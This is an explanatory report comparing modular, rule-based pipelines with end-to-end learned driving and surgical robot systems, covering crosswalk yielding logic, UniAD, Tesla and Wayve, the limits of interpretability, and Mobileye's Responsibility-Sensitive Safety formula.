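# Explicit specification and end-to-end learning in self-driving cars and surgical robots

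## Two ways to build a machine that drives or operates

Self-driving cars and surgical robots turn sensor readings into physical movement close to, or inside, human bodies. Engineers have two main ways to produce that movement. In a modular pipeline, they split the task into stages, such as perception, prediction, planning and control, and define the data that each stage passes to the next. In end-to-end learning, they train one system to go from raw sensor input to action, and it learns the intermediate steps during training instead of having engineers specify them. Road vehicles now use both designs, so driving gives the clearer comparison. The designs differ, for example, in how a car decides to slow for a pedestrian near a crossing.

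### The pedestrian in a modular pipeline

Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe the usual stages. Sensors deliver camera images, laser and radar returns and satellite positions. Localisation matches these against a stored map to find the car's exact position. Perception turns the raw data into a list of objects, each with a class, a position and a speed. Prediction estimates each object's probable path over the next several seconds. Planning uses all of this to produce a trajectory for the car, and control converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands.

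Autoware, an open-source driving system, publishes the rule that its planner applies at crossings. Somebody first has to draw the crossing into the map by hand and link it to the road, as Autoware's *Category crosswalk* instructs. The steps that follow are in Autoware's *Crosswalk* documentation. The planner receives the list of objects with their predicted paths and selects each pedestrian or cyclist whose path enters an area around the crossing. It then finds the point where the car and the person would meet and computes two times: TTC, the time the car needs to reach that point, and TTV, the time the person needs. The car may drive on in two cases:

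TTC + margin < TTV (the car is through well before the person arrives)

TTV + margin < TTC (the person is clear well before the car arrives)

Otherwise the planner inserts a stop. The documentation's example uses a margin of 4 seconds for the first test and 13 seconds for the second. Suppose the car is 40 metres from the meeting point and travelling at 10 metres per second, so that TTC is 4 seconds, and the pedestrian is 4.2 metres from that point and walking at 1.4 metres per second, so that TTV is 3 seconds. Neither inequality holds, so the car stops. If the pedestrian is instead 14 metres away, TTV is 10 seconds, and the car continues because 4 + 4 is less than 10. According to Autoware's *Driving through a crosswalk*, at a crossing without signals the car stops once, waits a few seconds, and resumes if its planned path is clear.

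An engineer can read every quantity in this chain and trace a bad stop to a particular number. The same documentation also describes weak points. Perception sometimes labels a tree or a pole as a pedestrian, and the car brakes suddenly. To prevent this, engineers canSet an option to ignore newly detected stationary objects at crossings with traffic lights, but it would also ignore a real person standing still whom the sensors picked up late. The planner yields only when the pedestrian signal is green or unknown. According to the package notes on ROS Index, a catalogue of robotics software, the prediction stage by default forecasts no paths for pedestrians near a red signal, so another component has to avoid someone who walks against the light. The planner also cannot apply its yielding rule to a pedestrian whom perception misses altogether.

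### The pedestrian in an end-to-end network

The Autoware Foundation's Robotaxi Working Group has also released an end-to-end model, which it describes in *AutoE2E* (2026). Its inputs are the images from six cameras, now and at seven earlier moments half a second apart; a sharper front image; a picture of the map, with crossings as one of its 14 layers; a picture of the chosen route; and 6.4 seconds of the car's own motion. The network merges the images into a grid of numbers that represents the surroundings from above. A small planner network reads that grid and puts out 64 pairs of numbers, an acceleration and a path curvature for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds. Simple equations of motion turn these into a path. For speed the equation is

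v(t) = max(v(t−1) + a(t) × 0.1, 0)

so for a car travelling at 10 metres per second, fifty successive accelerations of −2 metres per second squared mean a stop after five seconds and about 25 metres.

Slowing for the pedestrian is such a run of negative numbers. The network contains no time-to-collision test or margin. During training, an algorithm adjusted the planner to shrink the distance between its path and the path a human driver took. If drivers slowed in similar scenes, the network will tend to slow too. When it fails to slow, engineers have no line of code to correct, so they have to find or create more examples and train it again. AutoE2E is an early research model, and the group has not yet shown that it can drive a car in a closed-loop test, where its own actions change what the cameras record next.

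### The vocabulary

A policy is the function that maps what a system observes to the action it takes. The whole AutoE2E network is a policy; a surgical policy might map an endoscope image to the next movement of a needle holder. Engineers train policies mainly in two ways. Imitation learning adjusts the policy until it copies recorded expert behaviour. Pomerleau (1990), in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, trained a network to steer a van from under five minutes of a human driver's responses. Reinforcement learning lets the policy act, scores the outcome with a numerical reward, and changes the policy to raise the score. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) describes how the British company Wayve used reinforcement learning in 2019 to teach a car to follow a lane on quiet country roads. Someone has to choose the numbers in the reward, which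 for a surgical robot might add points for a closed wound and subtract them for force on the tissue.

A specification is an explicit, checkable statement of what a system must achieve or must never do. The two inequalities above together form one. In surgery, a specification can be a plan for the operation or a prohibition, such as a no-go zone around an artery. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) describes the TSolution One, a robot for knee and hip operations that mills bone according to a plan for the individual patient while the surgeon watches.

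An intermediate representation is readable output inside a system, such as Autoware's list of objects, which people and other programs can check. However, *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) notes that modular systems commonly compress moving objects into three-dimensional boxes. A planner cannot use information the box leaves out, such as where a pedestrian is looking.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as place, speed and weather, for which engineers designed a system. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a traffic jam assistant that steers and controls speed only in freeway jams. A surgical robot's domain would include the procedures and organs its makers intend it for.

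Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. The AutoE2E group may have measured a severe case when it tested UniAD, a well-known driving network from 2023, on European road scenes from a dataset UniAD had not been trained on. Three seconds ahead, UniAD's predicted position was on average 10.1 metres from the car's actual position. The error was 2.0 metres for AutoE2E, which was tuned to those roads, and 3.2 metres for a prediction that simply assumed the car would keep its current velocity. The group attributes the gap to the change of data and does not treat it as a fair comparison of the two networks.

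A policy's own errors can also cause the shift. A network trained only on well-centred driving has no examples of returning to the centre, so small errors carry the car off the road. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) therefore trained NVIDIA's steering network with additional shifted and rotated images, each labelled with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. A surgical policy trained ex vivo, on tissue outside a living body, would similarly lack examples of the breathing and bleeding it would encounter in a patient.

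### Learned, trained jointly, written down

People arguing about these designs often conflate three properties that can vary independently: whether the components are learned, whether engineers train them jointly, and whether anyone has written down the goals and limits.

Learning is common in modular systems. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) define a modular system as one in which each part has a clear meaning, whether it is learned or engineered by hand. Both worked at Mobileye, a company with a commercial stake in the modular approach. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision*, which favours end-to-end learning, treats hand-coded planning as a defining feature of modular driving. That definition makes modular design look much more rigid than it has to be.

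In joint training, an error in the final action leads to adjustments in every stage, including the early ones that process images. Systems called "end-to-end" do this to very different degrees. AutoE2E took about 98% of its network's 79.9 million parameters from an earlier vision model and kept them fixed; training on driving paths changed only 1.4 million. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded and applies it to any learned system whose final objective is a driving action or plan.

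Whether to include written limits is a separate choice from whether to make the system modular or train it jointly. Engineers can put a speed cap or a collision check around a jointly trained network, or build a modular system whose learned planner contains no rule about pedestrians.

A system trained end to end can still expose outputs that people can check. UniAD, the standard example, has modules that detect and track objects, draw a map, forecast motion and plan. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) describes how its developers optimised these modules together toward the final plan. According to Guan and colleagues, some of these extra outputs only help during training, and engineers remove them before the system goes on the road. Others stay visible in operation, where a monitor can compare them with the map or the sensor data. Even if a network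 outputs only a trajectory, another program can test it for collisions before the car follows it.

However, a readable output is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network can hold the correct route and still fail to follow it. AutoE2E has a component that redraws the intended route from the network's internal data, and the drawing overlaps the true route almost perfectly (0.999 on a scale where 1 is identical). Yet on a strict measure, the planned path kept the car inside the route corridor for only 40 to 42% of steps.

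### What makes these tasks safety-critical

A wrong cut or a late brake can kill, and no one can undo it or try again. The acceptable failure rate is therefore very small. It is smaller still for a widely used product because, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out, a driving system has to work on many cars for many years.

Success rates that would be good in other areas of engineering can be too low for driving or surgery. NVIDIA's 2016 car steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical drive in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns. In their simulator, Bojarski and colleagues counted each human takeover as six seconds of human driving, and by that measure 98% means one takeover every five minutes.

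### Levels of automation

The common scale for road vehicles is set out in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE. It runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation. At Level 1 a feature assists the driver. At Level 2 it handles steering and speed together, but the driver must watch the road at all times. From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving while it is engaged, though at Level 3 a human must still take over on request. At Level 4 the system can manage even if nobody responds, and Level 5 extends this to every road and condition that a human driver could manage. Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation* reproduces an older wording that makes these differences clear. The levels apply to the feature in use at a given moment and describe the role that its design assigns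 to the human. They do not measure how well the feature drives or indicate whether it is modular or end-to-end.

Surgical scales copy the idea. At Level 1 in the scheme of Lee and colleagues, the surgeon controls the robot continuously. A Level 2 robot carries out preprogrammed actions for a specific task, and a Level 3 robot can also generate a strategy for the individual patient, which the surgeon reviews. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* summarizes Level 4 as whole procedures with minimal human intervention and Level 5 as surgery with no human involved. Lee and colleagues found 49 surgical robots among US clearances from 2015 to 2023, of which 42 were at Level 1, four at Level 2 and three at Level 3. Other authors apply the numbers differently, so a surgical level means little unless the reader knows whose scale it comes from. For example, *Surgery 4.0* rates robotic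 bone milling at Level 4, while Lee and colleagues put it at Level 3.

### A short history

End-to-end driving is older than most of the modular systems it now competes with. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1989) presented a network with a single hidden layer of 29 units that used a coarse camera image and laser range data to choose among 45 steering directions. After about half an hour of training on 1,200 simulated road images, it drove a van along a 400-metre wooded path at half a metre per second. A conventional image-processing program had driven the same path at twice the speed, but only after months of tuning. Modular engineering then became the leading approach, helped by a series of races run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. No vehicle finished the desert course in 2004, but five finished in 2005. The 2007 race was held on city streets with traffic, and the winner, Boss, had a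 layered design. Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2008) explain in *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* that Boss's perception system supplied an obstacle map, a list of moving vehicles and the car's position on the road. Separate layers then chose the streets, handled lane changes and right of way, and picked the best of many candidate trajectories.

The learned approach returned with NVIDIA's 2016 network, which mapped images from one front camera to steering commands after training on data from about 72 hours of driving. Bojarski and colleagues built it to avoid writing "if, then, else" rules about lane markings and other cars. It controlled only steering, and for years such systems were limited to simple roads. Learned systems grew larger from about 2023. UniAD combined perception, prediction and planning in one network, and in 2024 Tesla replaced the hand-written driving code in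 its consumer system with a learned network. Nebot and Berrio Perez call the new generation large driving models, by analogy with large language models. Developers train them first to imitate human drivers on data from whole fleets, then with reinforcement learning on rare and dangerous cases. Nebot and Berrio Perez regard this as the dominant commercial strategy, though much of their evidence comes from the companies that sell these systems.

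Engineers now defend three positions. Advocates of end-to-end learning argue that a single system trained on enough experience will handle situations that no rule-writer foresaw, and that hand-designed interfaces discard information it needs. Advocates of explicit specification argue that people must write down a machine's goal and prohibitions, and be able to check them, before it acts where its mistakes are permanent. Advocates of a combined design would have a learned policy propose each action and a separate runtime safety layer block or change any action that breaks a written limit.

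## The case for learning the whole task end to end

Tesla and Wayve make the fullest public case for end-to-end learning, but both sell the systems they are defending, and most of their evidence is video they selected. Tesla's account carries some extra weight because the company spent years on the alternative. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, told a computer vision workshop that Tesla had used an explicit modular design because it was easier to debug, and gave it up because human preferences were so hard to put into code. Wayve, a London company, began with the learned approach in 2017. In Sequoia Capital's late 2025 podcast interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, recalls hundreds of meetings in which people in the industry objected that such a system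 could not be safe or interpretable.

### Values that are hard to write down

A hand-written planner often scores many candidate paths and picks the cheapest. The score might be:

cost = w₁ × water crossed + w₂ × time in the oncoming lane + w₃ × harshness of braking + …

Engineers have to choose the weights. Elluswamy's standard example is a road with a large puddle on the car's side and no oncoming traffic. Suppose the engineers set the penalty for driving through the puddle at 5 and the penalty for entering the oncoming lane at 50. The car then drives through the water, even on a straight road where most people would go round it. If they cut the second penalty to 3, the car goes round the puddle, even just before a blind bend. They can make the penalty depend on how far the car can see, then on speed, and then on what might be hidden behind a parked van. Braking is a milder case of the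 same problem. A car can brake early and gently or late and hard, and which one passengers prefer varies with speed and situation.

Tesla trains its system to copy drivers rather than setting the weights by hand. In a post quoted by Teslarati, Elluswamy argues that robots trained on human data learn values "aligned with what humans value".

The puddle example illustrates the argument well but is weak evidence for it. An engineer could set the penalty for entering the oncoming lane according to the probability of a collision, given the visible distance and the speeds involved, and that one term would also cover roadworks and parked vans. Elluswamy mostly compares the network with fixed penalties and independent rules, the weakest version of the modular design, and did not show a modular car failing at the same puddle.

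Human driving also reflects both good and bad values. In a June 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy said that the worst human drivers do horrible things for no good reason. A network that copied everybody would copy them too, so Tesla has to choose which driving to learn from. Tesla also adds penalties during training. In an earlier talk of the same title, Elluswamy (2026) was asked about collisions in Tesla's simulator and answered that the penalty can come from a learned model or from explicit collision checks. Part of the goal is therefore still written down during training.

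### Rules that multiply and conflict

The sensible rules "stay out of the oncoming lane" and "avoid puddles" contradict each other on Elluswamy's wet road, so engineers need a third rule to resolve the conflict. Elluswamy calls such conflicts tiny trolley problems and thinks driving is full of them. In one of Tesla's videos, a car waits for a line of chickens to cross, including a straggler. In another, a car backs up and drives around geese standing on the road. Small cues, such as how the birds move their legs, distinguish birds that are crossing from birds that are standing around. A team building a modular system would need a detector for chicken legs, a forecast of where the chicken is going and a rule for each case, and Elluswamy doubts that anyone should attempt this.

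Wayve makes the same argument about safety logic. Its vice president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, told Reuters that pre-programmed logic "becomes brittle" in situations nobody predicted (Claims Journal, *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans*, 2026). Kendall's example, from the day of the interview, was a road worker at a pedestrian crossing who was unrolling something like a carpet and did not want to cross. A rule to yield to anyone at a crossing would have stopped the car unnecessarily.

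Rules also multiply with places and vehicles. Drawing on two decades of work on automated driving, Dickmann (2025) writes in *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg* that with older, rule-based engineering, each new region or car model meant redoing part of the development work and the safety argument. Wayve instead trains one large base model on data from many vehicles and countries, then specialises it. Kendall says over 99% of the cost and effort goes into the base model.

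Wayve's experience abroad complicates the argument. Kendall divides driving into safety, flow (how smooth the ride is) and utility (navigation, signs and the local rules of the road). Safety and flow carried over to new countries almost unchanged, but utility did not. After moving from Britain to the United States, the system needed hundreds of hours of new data to come within 10% of its best performance. The network learned to turn right at a red light in the United States and had to learn not to in Germany. That rule is already in traffic law, and a programmer could add it in a line. Learning seems to help least with the parts of driving that written rules already cover, and most with the rest.

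### What an interface discards

Elluswamy argues that the interface between perception and planning, such as an object list with fixed fields, can lose critical information, especially about uncertainty. If the perception system gives a 60% probability that a shape behind a van is a child, but the list allows only "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", the planner cannot respond to the uncertainty by slowing down a little. Engineers can pass probabilities to the planner instead, but Elluswamy thinks this works poorly in practice.

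In Tesla's most impressive example, a car ahead on the motorway started to spin, hit the barrier and bounced back into the Tesla's lane. The Tesla was already braking, at roughly 4 metres per second squared, before the other car reached the barrier. The other car was then moving out of the Tesla's path, so a simple collision check on its predicted path would have shown no danger of a crash. Elluswamy points to the car's rotation, which was faster than a lane change requires. Rate of rotation is a single number that an object list could easily include, so the better argument for learning is that engineers do not know in advance which number will matter.

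Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company and Tesla's main rival, agrees. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. Waymo still uses separate modules, one of which divides the scene into objects. But that module appears to describe each object with a vector, a string of numbers whose meaning the network learns in training. For a pedestrian, the numbers might encode the position of the head and arms. Information loss is therefore an objection to hand-chosen fields, and a modular system can avoid much of it by learning what information to pass between modules.

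### Correcting every stage from the final error

Joint training determines what goes into such a vector. Call the early part of a network f, which turns images x into internal numbers z, and the later part g, which turns z into an action a. Training compares a with what the human driver did and computes an error L. The effect of any early parameter θ on that error is a product:

dL/dθ = dL/da × da/dz × dz/dθ

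The training algorithm computes this quantity, the gradient, for every parameter and shifts each one slightly in the direction that reduces L.

Separately trained modules get no such signal. Suppose a detector misplaces a cyclist just ahead and a parked car on the far side of the road, each by half a metre. A typical detection score counts the errors equally, although only the error in the cyclist's position could cause a crash. Guan and colleagues argue more generally that perception modules often optimise scores only weakly related to planning. In a jointly trained system, the cyclist's position has a large effect on L and the parked car's has almost none, so training mainly corrects the cyclist's position.

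A system can be trained end to end and still have separate modules. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov has pointed out that "end-to-end" describes a way of training and does not dictate an architecture. According to Understanding AI, Waymo uses errors in its system's final output to adjust all three of the system's main components.

Joint training has a problem that Elluswamy calls the curse of dimensionality. Captaincaptain's notes on the slides, in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, calculate that seven cameras recording 36 frames a second, at 5 million pixels a frame, produce about 1.5 billion pieces of input over 30 seconds when the frames are divided into patches of 5 by 5 pixels. Elluswamy puts the total at around two billion. The output is two numbers, the next steering and acceleration. Many false patterns could link the input to the output, and Elluswamy mentions a network that brakes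 because tree branches are shaking.

*A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, by the blogger qwagrox, gives a more realistic case. Drivers usually brake when the car in front shows its brake lights, but often both are responding to a red light further on. A network can learn to follow the brake lights without learning why drivers brake. Tesla's remedies are to pick out unusual clips from its customers' cars and to train the network on additional outputs that tie pixels to real objects.

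### The analogy with games and language

Elluswamy also bets on what the computer scientist Richard Sutton named the bitter lesson. Researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, only for general methods that used more computation and data to overtake those programs. In a passage quoted in Stratechery's *Elon Dreams and Bitter Lessons*, Sutton warns against "building in how we think we think". Kendall sees the same pattern in language models and game-playing programs, where learned systems beat anything people could code by hand, and expects robotics to follow.

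The record in those fields is strong, so the dispute is about how well it transfers. Go, the board game that DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered, has exact rules and a definite winner, and a program can lose millions of games without harming anyone. Kendall acknowledges that AlphaGo had a perfect simulator and agrees with an industry saying that whoever had a perfect simulator of driving would already have solved driving. Language models had no simulator, but people can tolerate a wrong sentence from a chatbot more easily than a wrong turn from a car. Kendall says that a driving company cannot simply add data and hope that hallucinations, a language model's confident errors, disappear. Success in those other fields is good reason to expect more capable learned drivers, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they will fail, which is crucial in a safety-critical system.

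Elluswamy applies the argument to every robot that turns rich sensor data into a few actions, which would include surgical robots. Kendall is more cautious about manipulation, meaning work with hands or tools, and compares its maturity to that of self-driving in 2015. Data is scarce and touch sensing remains difficult, and both problems apply to suturing because it is a form of manipulation.

### Inside a current system

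Tesla's network takes in camera video, the route, the car's speed and other motion data, and sound, which helps it detect sirens. An encoder compresses these inputs into a shared internal representation, which the network uses to produce the next steering and acceleration command 36 times a second. Elluswamy considers the steady timing an advantage, because a conventional program with many branches can take longer in a complicated scene. The network can also identify the space that objects occupy, traffic lights, signs and road edges, or reconstruct the scene in three dimensions. Wayve's design is similar but accepts different sensors. The car Dickmann rode in had a ring of cameras and a front radar, but no lidar (laser ranging).

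Neither company has published its training loss, the formula for the error that training reduces. UniAD, the 2023 research network, is fully public and shows how the parts can fit together. Its developers trained it on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 drives in Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long, of which 700 are for training. An encoder merges images from six cameras into a grid seen from above. Separate modules handle tracking, mapping, forecasting and estimating which grid cells will be occupied. They pass one another learned vectors along with their readable outputs. The planner, a trajectory decoder, combines this information with a command (left, right or straight on) and outputs six positions for the next three seconds.

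UniAD's developers first trained tracking and mapping alone, and then everything together on a sum of five errors:

L = L(tracking) + L(mapping) + L(motion) + L(occupancy) + L(planning)

The planning term has two parts. One is the distance between the planned positions and those the human driver reached. The other grows as the car's outline, enlarged by a margin, overlaps more with the outlines of other road users.

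To save memory, the developers froze the image network and the grid encoder during the joint training stage, so planning errors never corrected the earliest parts of the system. They also wrote collision avoidance in by hand, both in the training loss and in an optimisation step that, during operation, moves the planned path away from cells the network predicts will be occupied. This leading example of end-to-end driving therefore relies less on the full benefit of joint training, and more on hand-written objectives, than one would expect from the general case for the approach.

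Newer systems add language. To build a vision-language-action model, developers take a network already trained on images and text and train it further to output movement. The same network can then describe a scene, answer a question about it and produce a path. Waymo's research model EMMA, which builds on Google's Gemini, takes camera images and outputs a planned trajectory, the objects it detects and the layout of the road. Waymo found that EMMA judged space poorly and needed too much computing power for use on the road. Waymo's commercial cars therefore run a related model alongside a faster module that combines lidar, cameras and other sensors.

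Wayve's version is LINGO, which can comment on its driving and answer questions about what is risky. In late 2025 Wayve demonstrated it on computers outside the car, because the chips then on the market were too small to run it. Text also takes time to generate. Elluswamy's solution is to have the network write out its reasoning only when needed, such as at a closed road with a detour sign, or to use the reasoning in training and omit it in the car.

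### Replies to the charge of opacity

Engineers cannot read a rule out of this kind of network. Nissan plans to sell cars with Wayve's system, and its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, calls the system the most advanced available but told Reuters that it is "difficult to peer into it". Kendall partly concedes the point. Good tools for studying networks now exist, but Kendall thinks it naive to expect anyone to trace an intelligent machine's action to one line of code or a single factor.

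According to Elluswamy, if a car parks too close to its neighbour, engineers can inspect the three-dimensional reconstruction to see whether the network had the geometry wrong. If the car drives into a closed road, they can check whether the network's written reasoning mentioned the closure. He said in the June talk that these checks let Tesla make guarantees about rare situations.

That claim is too strong, because an explanation can be correct without having caused the action. An auxiliary output and the action both branch off from the shared representation, and Elluswamy says that Tesla can detach auxiliary outputs when the car drives. If the steering is the same without an output, that output did not cause it. A correct drawing of a cyclist shows that the network contains the information, but not that the planner used it. AutoE2E, for example, redrew its route almost perfectly but still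 planned paths that left the route.

Reasoning text that a network generates before it acts is a better candidate because the action can depend on it, but the text may still have no influence. For example, the network that learned to brake for brake lights might correctly write that the traffic light at a junction is red, but brake because the car in front is braking. An engineer could find this out only by intervening, for example by changing the sentence while keeping the images the same, or by removing the car in front while keeping the red light. Elluswamy reported no such test in any of the three talks. Guan and colleagues list the link between language and action among the field's open problems.

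Tesla's learned world model, a second network that acts as a simulator, is more useful here because it allows such interventions. Given the past video and an action, it generates what the eight cameras would record next. The driving network responds with a new action, and the cycle repeats. Tesla uses the simulator to replay old failures. In one, a car passed too close to a person walking a dog at night, and the human driver intervened. In the replay, the newer network steers wider. Engineers can also change one element, such as making a car in the next lane cut in, while keeping the rest of the scene the same, so that any change in the response is due to that element.

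But the simulator also makes errors. In the replay with the dog walker, a stop sign had disappeared, which Elluswamy dismissed as unimportant to the test. He was probably right, but an engineer who does not know which details affect a network's behaviour cannot always tell which ones the simulator can safely omit. Elluswamy argues that the simulator and the driving network can each be used to check the other because Tesla trains them differently. But both are trained on the same recordings, so they can have the same gaps.

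### The written rules that remain in late 2026

Tesla has disclosed a few checks. Explicit collision tests can supply penalties during training. Each car has two computers that run copies of the same network, compare results and can take over from each other. This protects against a failed chip or power supply, but both copies are likely to make the same driving mistake. Tesla also limits where and how its robotaxis run. In 2025 its Austin cars left the driver's seat empty only below 40 miles per hour and carried a safety monitor in the passenger seat. Tesla removed the monitors in early 2026, and by June it was running cars without an onboard supervisor in Austin, Houston and Dallas. Nebot and Berrio Perez add that remote staff could watch the cars during the Austin pilot and potentially intervene. Elluswamy did not say in any of the talks whether the cars have a runtime safety layer, meaning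 separate code that can block or change the network's commands before they reach the brakes and steering.

Wayve's position is less clear. Kendall rejects hybrids that put hard constraints around a learned driver, arguing that they often combine the disadvantages of both approaches. Yet Kendall insists that the system must be safe by design, and Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, in a February 2026 funding announcement, credits Wayve with a "safety-by-design architecture". Understanding AI noticed a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram but found no explanation of how it works. An earlier Wayve post described an emergency reflex that the company trains in simulation, suggesting that at least part of this safety mechanism is learned. By July 2026, according to Claims Journal, Wayve's driving engine was producing a safety map and using it to identify safe paths. Wayve has not made clear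 whether an explicitly written test then rejects the unsafe paths.

Other documents show written requirements around the network. The University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes a framework that the university and Wayve developed for testing driving datasets against the operational design domain. The framework specifies what the training and test data must cover and leaves the car's actions to the network. In 2026, Wayve was advertising for someone to make sure that its first robotaxi and carmaker products had a credible safety case, the structured argument that a product is safe enough to release. Dickmann was cautiously optimistic after the test ride but still considered it an open question how to structure such a case for an opaque model.

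For now, the clearest check on Wayve's robotaxis is a human driver. On 3 September, Wayve launched supervised rides with Uber across London, excluding the airports (Wayve, 2026). *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the cars are licensed as private hire vehicles, which by law need a human driver. Britain had opened a permit route for driverless taxis in May, but the service did not use it.

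## The case for writing down the goal and the rules

Before a company can take the human driver out of a car, it has to persuade regulators, insurers and eventually courts that the car will behave acceptably. Advocates of explicit specification argue that this is much easier if engineers have written down what acceptable behaviour is. The Israeli company Mobileye makes the fullest version of this argument. It has a financial interest in the outcome because it sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems to carmakers and, according to Popa's *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027* (2026), also plans to run robotaxis itself. Amnon Shashua and Shai Shalev-Shwartz wrote most of the papers and posts setting out the company's position. Shashua was Mobileye's chief executive for most of that time but has since stepped down, according to Globes' *Amnon Shashua doubles down on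 doubleAI* (2026).

### What a written rule makes possible

Many drivers roll through stop signs at walking pace, so a network that imitates drivers will tend to do the same. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), in *Autonomous decisions*, cite Elon Musk's account of how Tesla solved this by removing rolling stops from the training data. Tesla's engineers still applied the rule "come to a complete stop", but to the recordings instead of the car. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz suspect that mistakes are harder to find in a selection of data than in code, because programmers have fewer established methods for finding them there. An inspector can read a line of code and see that it requires a speed of zero, but to check the filter they would have to learn which clips it removed and then test how a network trained on the rest behaves.

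Engineers can also change a written rule on the day the law changes. If a country bans right turns at red lights from 1 January, an engineer can edit one condition in a rule-based planner. A network trained by imitation needs examples of drivers obeying the new rule, which hardly exist before that date. Its developers could simulate some, or delete right turns at red lights from the data, but they would then have to check that retraining had not altered something else. Wayve met a similar difficulty when it moved to the United States. Mobileye's *What are some common misconceptions in the AV industry?* (2026) lists the difficulty of modifying them for different regulatory frameworks among the main drawbacks of end-to-end systems.

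A rule can be tested without the rest of the car, including its cameras and neural networks. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) translates Mobileye's rule for following distance into the language of KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems in which a computer controls continuous motion. The paper proves that, under the model's assumptions, a car obeying the rule does not run into the car ahead. It then turns the model into Python code, by steps that preserve the proof, and compares it with simulated traffic.

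Mobileye puts the most weight on responsibility. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, accept that a self-driving car should fail no more often than people do, but consider that standard too weak. The human average includes drivers who are drunk or texting, so a car could beat it and still take risks that no careful driver would take. They want each company to disclose where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk, which requires the company to have drawn that line.

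### Mobileye's argument for dividing the system

The 2024 post also gives a statistical reason for building a driving system in parts. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz divide a learned system's error into two components:

total error = approximation error + generalisation error

Approximation error, or bias, arises when a design cannot represent something that matters, such as where a pedestrian is looking. Generalisation error, or variance, arises when a system fits its training examples but fails on new ones. A network that maps pixels directly to steering has less approximation error, but its developers need huge amounts of data to reduce its generalisation error. A pipeline has some approximation error but, in Mobileye's analysis, needs far less data.

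The post compares this with the way ChatGPT multiplies. When a user asks for 3,456 × 3,678, the system writes and runs a short program, because a calculator is more reliable than a network that has learned to predict digits. The comparison works for parts of driving that have an exact answer, such as a car's stopping distance once somebody has settled how hard the car can brake. Nobody has a formula for whether the road worker with the carpet in Wayve's example wants to cross. The argument therefore supports writing down part of the task, which is what Mobileye does in its products. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes a blend of end-to-end learning and purpose-built algorithms, with written logic for safety principles that "don't need to be learned".

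Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz offered Waymo as proof that an engineered system can represent enough of the world to drive safely, and pointed out that no system had yet learned to do so by collecting data alone. Both arguments are weaker now. Waymo trains its modules jointly, so its record is weak evidence that a hand-chosen list of objects is enough, and Tesla's unsupervised robotaxis may be a counterexample to the second claim.

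### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out Mobileye's best-known specification in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They start with a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with other cars in front, behind and on both sides. Nothing it does can guarantee that the others won't hit it, and the only way to be sure of never being in that position is not to drive. They therefore replace the goal of never being in a crash with the goal of never causing one.

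Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a mathematical account of what counts as causing a crash. It is an interpretation of the duty of care, the tort law principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS turns five common-sense rules into formulas: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on your right of way, be careful where you cannot see far, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

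For the rule about hitting someone from behind, the worst case is that the car in front brakes as hard as possible while the car behind is still speeding up. The minimum safe distance is

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car, t is the rear car's response time, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. The rear car then brakes at b or harder, and the front car brakes at no more than B. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the braking distance of the front car.

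Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, a is 2 metres per second squared, b is 4 and B is 8. Then

d = 20 + 1 + 22²/8 − 20²/16 = 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres

If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 instead of 4, the third term falls to 40.3 and the safe distance to about 36.3 metres. The formula is exact, but people choose its parameters by judgement, and changing this one assumption shortens the gap by more than a third.

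Those judgements involve a trade-off between caution and usefulness. If a car had to allow for the vehicle ahead stopping dead, the formula would lose its last term and the car would have to keep 81.5 metres back. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would make normal traffic impossible. A lower value of B makes the car more useful on a busy road, but some real vehicles will brake harder than the formula assumes, and then its guarantee no longer holds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, which could differ between human and robotic drivers and between dry, wet and icy roads.

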